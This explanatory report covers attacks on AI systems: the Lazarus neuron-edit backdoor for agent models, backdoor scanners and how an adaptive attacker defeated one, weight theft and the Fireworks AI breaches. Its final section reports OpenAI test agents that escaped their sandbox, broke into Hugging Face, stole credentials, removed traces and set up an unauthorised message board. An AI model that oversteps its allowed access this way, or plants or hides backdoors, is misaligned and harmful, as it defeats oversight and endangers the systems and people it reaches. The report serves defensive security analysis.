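A false answer about the moon does little harm, but many newer models run as agents that can execute commands on a user's computer. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi et al., 2026), a study mainly by Microsoft researchers, shows that an attacker can use a method called Lazarus to plant a harmful command in such a model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons.

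A neuron in a language model is a small unit that responds to certain patterns in the preceding text and makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Some neurons are nearly inactive, and switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. Lazarus repurposes a few of these, so the model loses almost none of its existing abilities. The repurposed neurons remain inactive on ordinary text, but when the trigger appears they make the model write the attacker's chosen output.

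The researchers tested three open models. The table shows results for two of them, with 8 billion and 27 billion weights, when the trigger appeared while the agent was working. The researchers adjusted the edited neurons using examples, which are records of agents at work.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate | Planted output without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | Never |
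| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | Never |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | Never |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | Never |

The seven neurons in the smaller model were in a layer of more than 12,000. More examples made the attack on the larger model much more reliable. In the smaller model, where the attack already succeeded nearly 99% of the time, more examples mainly helped keep the model's other predictions unchanged.

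These rates measure whether the model predicted the whole planted output, here a harmless test message, at the right point in a recorded session. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they still need tests in which triggered agents act freely. Each agent program also accepts commands only in its own format. When the researchers trained one edit of the 27-billion-weight model to work with several formats, the success rates were 26% and 75% in two formats from its training examples and 40% in a format outside them.

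Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as "invisible to benchmarks". They tested the 27-billion-weight model and two edited versions on two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems. On the first set, the original scored 61.7% and the edited versions scored 57.5% and 60.4%. On the second, the original scored 65.8% and the edited versions scored 65.4% and 65.8%. The original also completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 37 for each edited version. A difference of four tasks could easily be chance, and a user who had never tested the original would have no reason to be suspicious. But the edited versions mostly scored a little lower, so the edit may slightly weaken the model in a way that a larger test would reveal.

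A third party could carry out such an attack by uploading a modified copy of an open model. Such copies are common because users often prefer a version that somebody has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. An insider at a developer could also do it if they can write to the weights before the company deploys the model. Neither would need the computing power to train a model. A planted command runs with the agent's own permissions, so the harm would depend on what the agent is allowed to do.

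The attacker may not need much expertise either. Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, discovered the basic idea autonomously in February 2026, but they also call this a "targeted use" of the program, which suggests that somebody directed the search. The researchers then spent months developing and testing the method, and told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere about it before publication.

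### Scanning a model for backdoors

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for a backdoor without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three signs that Microsoft found in poisoned models. When a trigger is present, the model's attention stays on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes unusually predictable. Poisoned models also tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and can be made to repeat parts of them. An incomplete or misspelled trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

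The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It needs the model's files but doesn't have to train anything. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms.

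Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it can miss other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether poisoned models reveal their triggers, using a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested random sampling rather than the complete scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors leak very little. A Lazarus edit may leak even less, because it changes only a few neurons and gives the rest of the model no poisoned examples to memorise.

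Zeng and colleagues built a different detector for their own attack. It looks for neurons whose weights have the unusual values that a Lazarus edit tends to produce, and it doesn't need a clean copy for comparison. In their test, it caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 2% and 26%. The edited checkpoints were also variants of the same three models they had used to train the detector, so a different kind of edit might be harder to catch.

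In another test, two AI models inspected 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, one at a time and without hints. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and flagged only one clean one, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean checkpoints and flagged 2%, but it identified only 56% of the edited ones and declared 41% clean.

### Why most alarms would be false

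A 9.7% false-alarm rate may sound tolerable, but altered models are probably rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 checkpoints, ten of them altered, and runs the Lazarus detector on all of them:

> 0.914 × 10 ≈ 9 altered checkpoints caught
>
> 0.097 × 99,990 ≈ 9,700 clean checkpoints flagged
>
> 9 ÷ (9 + 9,700) ≈ 0.1% of alarms correct

Only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. The website's staff couldn't investigate every flagged checkpoint by hand, and removing them all would anger thousands of honest publishers.

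The same detector would be much more useful to an investigator who already had reason to suspect tampering. If 10 of 20 checkpoints had been altered, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 1 of the 10 unaltered ones.

The website could also put the flagged checkpoints through a second test. If Claude Opus 5.5 inspected them and made its mistakes independently of the detector, about 190 false alarms and five altered checkpoints would remain flagged. People could examine that many, but half of the altered checkpoints would have gone undetected. The second test would also be slow, as Zeng and colleagues allowed up to two hours for each inspection.

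A scanner would need a false-alarm rate under 0.1% to keep false alarms below 100 on such a website. Demonstrating this rate would take about 3,000 clean checkpoints in a row without a false alarm, far more than any of these studies tested. Microsoft's scanner reportedly raised no false alarms, but it was tested on too few clean models to show whether it would be practical for a large website.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested another scanner on five altered and 17 clean models. The scanner labelled four of the altered models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Nobody could use it to approve a model for release, but a "backdoored" verdict would be a good reason to examine a model more closely.

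### Comparing a model with its declared base

A defender who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect copy. If the publisher claims that the copy is identical, any difference is a warning sign. If the publisher says they fine-tuned or compressed the model, many weights will have changed for harmless reasons. Zeng and colleagues recommend looking for a few neurons that have changed a lot, because ordinary fine-tuning and compression usually make smaller changes throughout the model. This works only if publishers declare the right base model and the website has a trustworthy copy of it.

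Khilar went further and tried to use the weight differences to identify the triggers of backdoors planted by fine-tuning. His method ranks tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. The raw ranking is of little use because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model produce similar rankings, so Khilar measures how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in several clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

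Khilar then showed that an attacker who knows what his method measures can defeat it by penalising that measurement while training the backdoor. The method failed on all eight models trained this way. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on normal prompts.

Khilar makes no claims about models with much more than a billion weights. He also cites TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, which concluded that analysing weights works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, and is much less effective on large, complex models.

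### What a signature can prove

Signing can prevent some of these attacks without anyone interpreting the weights. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest that records where a model came from, which earlier version it is based on and how people have fine-tuned it since. C2PA, a standard first developed to show the origin of photographs and videos, now also covers models and their training data.

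Whether a signature helps depends on when the attacker changes the weights and who signs the result:

| Attack | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder alters the file after the developer signs it | Yes |
| A stranger publishes an altered copy as the developer's own | Yes, if the user checks for the developer's signature |
| A publisher alters a model and signs it under their own name | No |
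| An insider alters the weights before the developer signs them | No |

PoisonGPT shows why users also have to check the signer's name. "EleuterAI" could have signed its model with its own valid key. Software would have rejected the file only if it required EleutherAI's key instead of accepting any valid signature.

Catching an insider requires records made before the model is signed. A developer can make unexplained changes between checkpoints visible by signing each checkpoint as soon as training produces it and having different people control the keys and the weights. Repeating the training to check the result is rarely feasible. Huynh and Hardouin point out that it would often cost too much, and that small random differences in how hardware and software perform calculations make it practically impossible to reproduce the exact weights.

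### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

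They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take an impossibly long time, such as trying every key. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as proofs in cryptography usually do.

How much they proved depends on what the bank can examine. If it can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. The small changes to an application in effect contain a valid digital signature, and the model changes its answer when it detects one. Without the signing key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Even someone who has seen many altered applications can't produce a new one without the key.

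A bank that can inspect the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company could hide a backdoor even from this bank in two simple types of model, both of which start from randomly chosen features. The company trains the model exactly as instructed on the correct data, but secretly manipulates the supposedly random numbers. Even somebody with all the weights and the training data could then detect the backdoor only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

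The proof for visible weights does not cover large language models, and it does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable. The Lazarus detector works because that particular edit leaves unusual values in the weights. Khilar lists later papers that extend the theory to larger image models and to a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. He also cites an argument that backdoors planted by poisoning training data cannot be hidden so well, because an investigator with the weights can recover any trigger that a model can learn from examples. Direct access to the weights may therefore make a backdoor easier to hide as well as easier to plant.

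Goldwasser and colleagues also considered how the bank might disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could require proof that the company followed the training procedure, but it would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training. Training the model further might not help, since they show that signature-based backdoors can survive it. The bank could also add small random changes to every application before the model processes it, which would spoil the hidden signature. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. If they are large, the random changes needed to disrupt them may make the model useless.

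With an agent, the user can also check each command before it runs, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Pallakonda and colleagues tested such a monitor on about 10,000 commands, some of them from their credential-stealing backdoor. A small classifier screened every command and passed the most suspicious ones to a language model, which assessed from the conversation whether the user's request justified them. The monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were copies of the same one, so the test does not show how well the monitor would detect others.

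## The Fireworks AI breaches and the theft of data and models

Banerjee and Aarne expected few ordinary criminals to corrupt AI models, because stealing pays better. Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, fit that expectation. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), so a single intruder could reach many companies' data.

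### The two breaches

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Someone had used its internal credentials to enter a limited number of customer accounts and read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. These variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and access keys. Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). By then the company had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, personal information or inference traffic (the prompts sent to a model and its answers), according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

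On the same day, a service provider told Uber that hackers had used stolen credentials to enter Uber's account. Four days later, Uber determined that the hackers had accessed drivers' personal information. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* takes these dates from Uber's notice to California's attorney general and reports that Uber confirmed the provider was Fireworks. Uber therefore knew of a serious loss almost four weeks before Fireworks published a wider account on 9 November.

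The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, they used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day and said it had seen no further successful access to its customer platform from 25 October. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data (reprinted in Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

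In the November update, Fireworks also revised its description of the first breach, saying the intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". The October bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks wrote it, but finding no evidence of further theft after three days of investigation is a weak reason to think that nothing else was taken.

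### Reports of stolen weights

杨's summary of Fireworks' updated statement refers to unfinished model weights, which agrees with the wording other outlets quoted from the company. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* and the Russian business magazine Инк give shorter accounts of the same statement. Both list model weights among the compromised data without calling them incomplete, which suggests a larger loss.

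The simplest explanation is that two outlets dropped the qualifier "incomplete". There is no good evidence that anyone took finished weights, though it is possible. Fireworks used the phrase "incomplete models" in its account of the first breach and described the second in vaguer terms.

An incomplete model is probably a checkpoint saved partway through a customer's training. It could still be valuable, because a late checkpoint may perform almost as well as the final model, and a thief who also has the customer's dataset could continue the training.

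### Drivers' licences and chat records

Reports of how many Uber drivers lost data range from 7,870 to nearly 150,000. The lower figure is the sum of the counts for three states:

> 3,430 (South Carolina) + 2,567 (Massachusetts) + 1,873 (Rhode Island) = 7,870

The three-state total of 7,870 leaves out California, where Uber also notified drivers, and Illinois, whose total was still pending. Инк reported that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers about the theft of names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The magazine gave no source for that figure, but it is plausible, because the three states have about 4% of the US population and scaling their counts up to the whole country gives a little under 200,000. So 7,870 is best treated as a minimum, and the national figure of 150,000 still needs confirmation.

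Инк also dated the start of the incident to 23 October. Uber heard about its loss on 9 October, so the loss must have come from the first breach. Uber said it had found no misuse of the data, and offered the drivers free credit monitoring.

The breach exposed user conversations from Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. Fireworks told Notion on 2 November about unauthorised access that at first seemed to involve only artificial test data. Notion cut the connection and deleted its files at Fireworks the next morning. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruder might have reached real customer records, and the list of compromised data was final two days later, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

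The stolen records were transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI assistant. Arghire (2026) reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that they came from fewer than 1% of workspaces and that most could not be attributed to anyone. The transcripts contained no author names or workspace numbers, but they did contain whatever users had typed, so a working password pasted into a chat could be misused even without the user's name.

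Fireworks said that its inference service keeps no customer data by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. This statement and Notion's account can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Notion told customers that it also used Fireworks for "classification jobs", which sorted past chats so that companies could see how their staff used AI. Such a job can leave files of old conversations on the provider's machines, even if the provider keeps nothing from live chats.

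### How a read-only key led to a tampered extension

The most elaborate consequence involved Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Its account, as Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* relate it, has four steps:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. With this key, the attacker could read files in a storage area that the two companies shared, but could not change them.
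2. The files included records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. The attacker used those credentials to enter other services that Cursor used, and found archived code, some support data and more credentials.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension where Cursor's marketplace would serve them to users.

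CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users had session records exposed and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials compromised. Even this small breach of confidentiality led to a breach of integrity. Cursor had given Fireworks read-only access, but the files contained passwords to systems where an intruder could also make changes.

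The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people received it. It carried the identifier of Anthropic's real extension, so it looked like a normal update. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, explained that the extension tried to install a backdoor in the older sense, a hidden way into a computer. The extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in remotely, tried to turn on remote login, and opened a connection to the attacker's server. The attack changed the software around a model but did not change the model's weights.

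Cursor expected the remote login to fail on most Windows and Mac computers, because the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. But Calum Hall, the head of Phorion, a security firm that analysed the extension, warned in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) that the backdoor was ready to use on any Mac whose owner had already enabled remote login. The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords. From the names, the attacker could tell which computers were worth returning to.

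Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, which closed the connection. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the attacker's key or the scripts that reopened the connection, so affected users had to delete these separately. Cursor first named one malicious version and later added a second. It detected the attacker's last activity on 1 November.

### Selling access to other people's models

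Fireworks said the evidence in the first breach pointed to a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking, in which thieves steal companies' keys to paid AI models, then use the models themselves or sell the access, and the companies are billed for it. Fireworks did not say who was behind the second breach.

According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the cloud security company Wiz followed two victims whose keys leaked through one of the platforms attacked that autumn. In both cases, someone tested the key with a single query within half an hour of the theft. Large-scale use began days later.

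| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before heavy use | Four days | Seven days |
| Calls to the model | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Calls per hour | About 27,000 | About 131,000 |
| Calls that succeeded | About 90% | More than 1 million |

Wiz estimated that the two companies' usage cost more than $100,000 at list prices. Google's investigators reported worse cases, with charges above $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they revoked the access. Because of the delays in Wiz's cases, the owners had several days to replace the key and avoid nearly all the cost. A spending limit would also have helped, since few companies' normal use jumps to tens of thousands of calls an hour.

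The first Fireworks breach fits this motive well. An evaluation job may call another company's model to grade answers, so its environment variables are a natural place to look for keys. The thieves seem to have come across the drivers' licences by chance. The tampered extension is harder to explain as a means of reselling access, though it searched for key names, which suggests that the attacker wanted more credentials. The attacker may have belonged to the group that broke into Fireworks or bought the Cursor key from that group.

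Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents between early October and early November. It found no weakness common to all of them and too little evidence to blame a single group. One of the platforms, Zeabur, announced that it would close as a result.

### What an AI company has to lose

Like any company, an AI company can lose passwords and billing records. It can also lose conversations, training sets and model weights, and what the owner can do after a theft depends on what was taken.

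| Stolen item | What the thief gains | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | Use of a service at the owner's expense | Revoke the key, which ends the access |
| Conversations | Whatever users typed, including secrets and unfinished work | Replace exposed passwords, but not make the rest private again |
| Training set | Personal records, and examples that were costly to collect | Warn the people in it |
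| Weights | A working copy of the model | Very little |

Conversations are unusually revealing because people explain their problems to a chatbot in full sentences and paste in documents. Training sets can be just as sensitive when a company builds them from its customers' records. Attackers have reason to want them at other companies too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder who reached internal datasets and credentials.

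A model's weights combine the results of all the data, computing power and staff time that went into it. Because weights are a file of numbers, a thief can make any number of copies and run them on other machines without contacting the owner. A stolen key, by contrast, stops working when its owner cancels it, because the thief has to present it to the owner's server. With stolen weights, the owner can't ban the thief's account, watch for misuse or correct a fault found later. The thief can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

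In a milder case in 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model continued to circulate. However, thieves still need hardware to run a large model, and a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

The size of the file gives the defender some help. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes:

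> 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
>
> at 125 megabytes per second: 16,000 seconds, or about 4.5 hours
>
> at 1 megabyte per second: 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

If a developer limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, stealing them can take several weeks instead of one night, which gives the developer much longer to notice. The limit does little to protect licence records and chat transcripts, because they are far smaller.

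### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, contains the best-known scale for rating how well model weights are protected. It defines five security levels by the strongest attack that a developer at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
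| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

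Each level adds to the defences of the one below. RAND recommended that developers keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, let as few people as possible read them, and plan for dishonest employees as well as outsiders. It judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Developers have claimed much less than that. In May 2025, Anthropic announced a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including a limit on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve certain actions. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target it specifically. The standard is close to RAND's level 3, which covers insiders more fully. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND level for each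 dangerous capability a model might reach. These levels are goals and don't show what security the company has achieved.

A developer's own security level protects only the copies of its weights that it controls. In the second breach, an intruder reached Fireworks' machines through another company's cloud. Anyone who had stored weights on those machines depended on the security of both Fireworks and its provider, however secure their own systems were.

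### Training data that a model repeats

A model can also reveal private data in response to ordinary queries. When a passage appears many times in the training data or is very unusual, the model may memorize it word for word. Someone who finds the right prompt can then extract it.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text. They looked for passages to which the model gave a much higher probability than a simpler measure, such as how well the passage compressed, would suggest. Of the 1,800 passages they checked, 604 were copied from the training data, and some of these contained people's names and contact details. The harm was limited because GPT-2's training data came from public web pages, but a model fine-tuned on customer records could repeat text that was never public.

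Post-training doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data instead. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. OpenAI then blocked this kind of request, which stopped the known attack but left the memorised text in the weights.

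Removing duplicate passages before training reduces memorisation, and removing personal details leaves less to memorise. A developer can also add a measured amount of random noise during training to limit how much any single record influences the weights. This method, called differential privacy, mathematically guarantees this limit but usually makes the model less accurate.

### Copying a model through its answers

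Queries can reveal parts of the model itself. Imagine a tiny language model that knows only three words. It boils each prompt down to two internal numbers, a and b, and then gives the three words these scores:

> a, b, a + b

An attacker who sees the scores for many prompts will notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two. This shows that the model uses only two internal numbers and reveals how its last layer combines them.

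Real models have the same weakness on a larger scale, because they compute scores for tens of thousands of words from a few thousand internal numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this weakness to recover the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The customer interface did not show all the scores, so they had to work them out from the limited information it gave. OpenAI changed the interface after the researchers reported the attack. The last layer alone is not enough to run a model.

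Distillation copies what a model can do without recovering any of its weights. The copier sends the model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains another model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a competitor does it against the owner's terms.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and said the developers had used services that resell it. People who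 steal model keys sell to a similar market, but nothing connects the keys from Fireworks to these campaigns.

DeepSeek had already responded to an earlier accusation of this kind. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, that it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages in its training data might contain some. The denial is hard to disprove because so much AI-generated text is now online, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts.

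Others, including Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, accused Anthropic of stealing training data itself. In 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of their books. The comparison makes it harder for Anthropic to present itself purely as a victim, but it has no bearing on whether the three companies did what Anthropic described.

The accusation is also stronger for some companies than for others, based on the numbers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total and would be a small part of a large model's training data, although well-chosen answers could teach it a particular skill. Thirteen million exchanges would be a substantial training set. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses and account records, which outsiders can't check without access to its logs.

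Developers can look for groups of accounts that send similar prompts at unusual rates and close those accounts. They can also show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. This gives anyone trying to copy the model less to train on, but makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its answer.

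## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, an intruder broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It did not know whose agents they were, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and that it had been testing their hacking ability internally.

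### A dataset that ran code

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. The harmful datasets in earlier sections taught a model something false or dangerous, but a dataset can also attack the computer that opens it. Datasets come in many formats, so a program called a loader converts each one into rows that other software can use. The uploader often supplies instructions for the loader, such as a configuration file that gives the location of the data. Some datasets include a script for the loader to run.

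Hugging Face's machines automatically process uploaded datasets so that people can preview and search them. The agents exploited two weaknesses in this process. The first allowed a configuration file to point the dataset loader at private files on Hugging Face's machine, and the loader returned their contents, including access keys, as if they were data. The second involved a template, a text with blanks for a program to fill in. The program ran part of the agents' text as a command. Hugging Face has since fixed both weaknesses.

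An attack of this kind differs from data poisoning in almost every practical respect.

| | Data poisoning | Dataset that carries code |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | What a model learns | What a computer does |
| When it takes effect | After someone trains a model on it | As soon as a machine processes it |
| Who is at risk | The developer and the model's users | Anyone who opens the dataset, even just to inspect it |
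| Main defence | Checking and filtering the examples | Refusing to run uploaded code, and processing uploads on a machine that holds no secrets |

A filter that looks for wrong labels or false claims would not have stopped the malicious dataset, because every example in it could have been accurate. Teams that scan untrusted datasets for poisoned examples also need protection against files that attack the system opening them, since scanning a file requires opening it.

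### From one machine to many

The dataset gave the agents control of a worker, one of the machines that process uploads. From there they collected credentials and used them to enter several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

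| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base on another company's machines |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and reaching the source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and removing traces |

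Some accounts give the attack's length as four and a half days and others as two and a half. The longer figure probably counts from the agents' first recorded action and the shorter one from their entry into Hugging Face.

On the evening of 11 July, the agents obtained a credential for a system account that several clusters shared. Someone had given this account full administrator rights by mistake, so the credential gave the agents administrator access to all of those clusters. noze argues that the intrusion depended more on ordinary errors like this than on unknown software flaws. The flaws let the agents in, but the agents would have done much less damage from a worker that held no useful keys.

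The agents took little compared with what they could reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they collected credentials for databases, cloud services, code repositories and the company's messaging system. The only customer content Hugging Face found they had opened was five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of AI models' hacking ability. They also read some records of searches on the dataset server. noze adds that they read an internal database without changing it, and that network records rule out bulk copying from it.

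However, OpenAI reported that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, copied some private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face.

### Detecting the agents and reading their log

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts eventually revealed the intrusion. The security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, about two days after the intrusion began.

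The company presented this as a success for AI-assisted detection, but the later reconstruction also revealed failures. Several monitoring tools raised alerts while the agents were spreading, noze reports, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. Most of the spread happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

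The investigators could reconstruct so much partly because they had retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents used as a base. Many of the commands were encrypted, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key. They then used their own AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days.

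Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading models hosted by other companies. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from passing through another company's servers. Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need one. This is sensible, though a reader who commented on the disclosure doubted that small companies would have the hardware.

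### What write access could have done

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model or dataset. It also checked its published software against the expected hashes and found no changes.

However, the agents had write access to source code, and noze reports that they opened a pull request (a proposed change) to see how the company's build system would react. A review found no unauthorised changes to the code. OpenAI also reported that an agent had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, all with write access to their owners' accounts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly calls the reassuring results "bounded findings", since finding no altered package does not show that nobody could have altered one.

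Write access matters so much at a model host because the host distributes other people's models. PoisonGPT's makers had to hope that users would overlook a missing letter in "EleutherAI". An intruder who could write to the real EleutherAI account could replace the model under its correct name, perhaps with a copy in which only a few neurons had changed. Suppose a model gets a million downloads a month and the replacement stays up for two days:

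> 1,000,000 ÷ 30 × 2 ≈ 67,000 altered copies

Some of those users would fine-tune the altered model and publish the result, so copies would keep spreading after the host restored the original. An intruder who controlled many accounts could alter many models at once.

Users who checked the developer's own signature would notice the swap, and users whose software accepted only one specific earlier version would also be safe.

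### Why OpenAI's agents attacked

OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models could be. Each task asks an agent to exploit a weakness in software and return a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards that make its public models refuse such work, because refusals would have hidden the models' full ability. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet, where some attacked Hugging Face. The research model did most of the damage.

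Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

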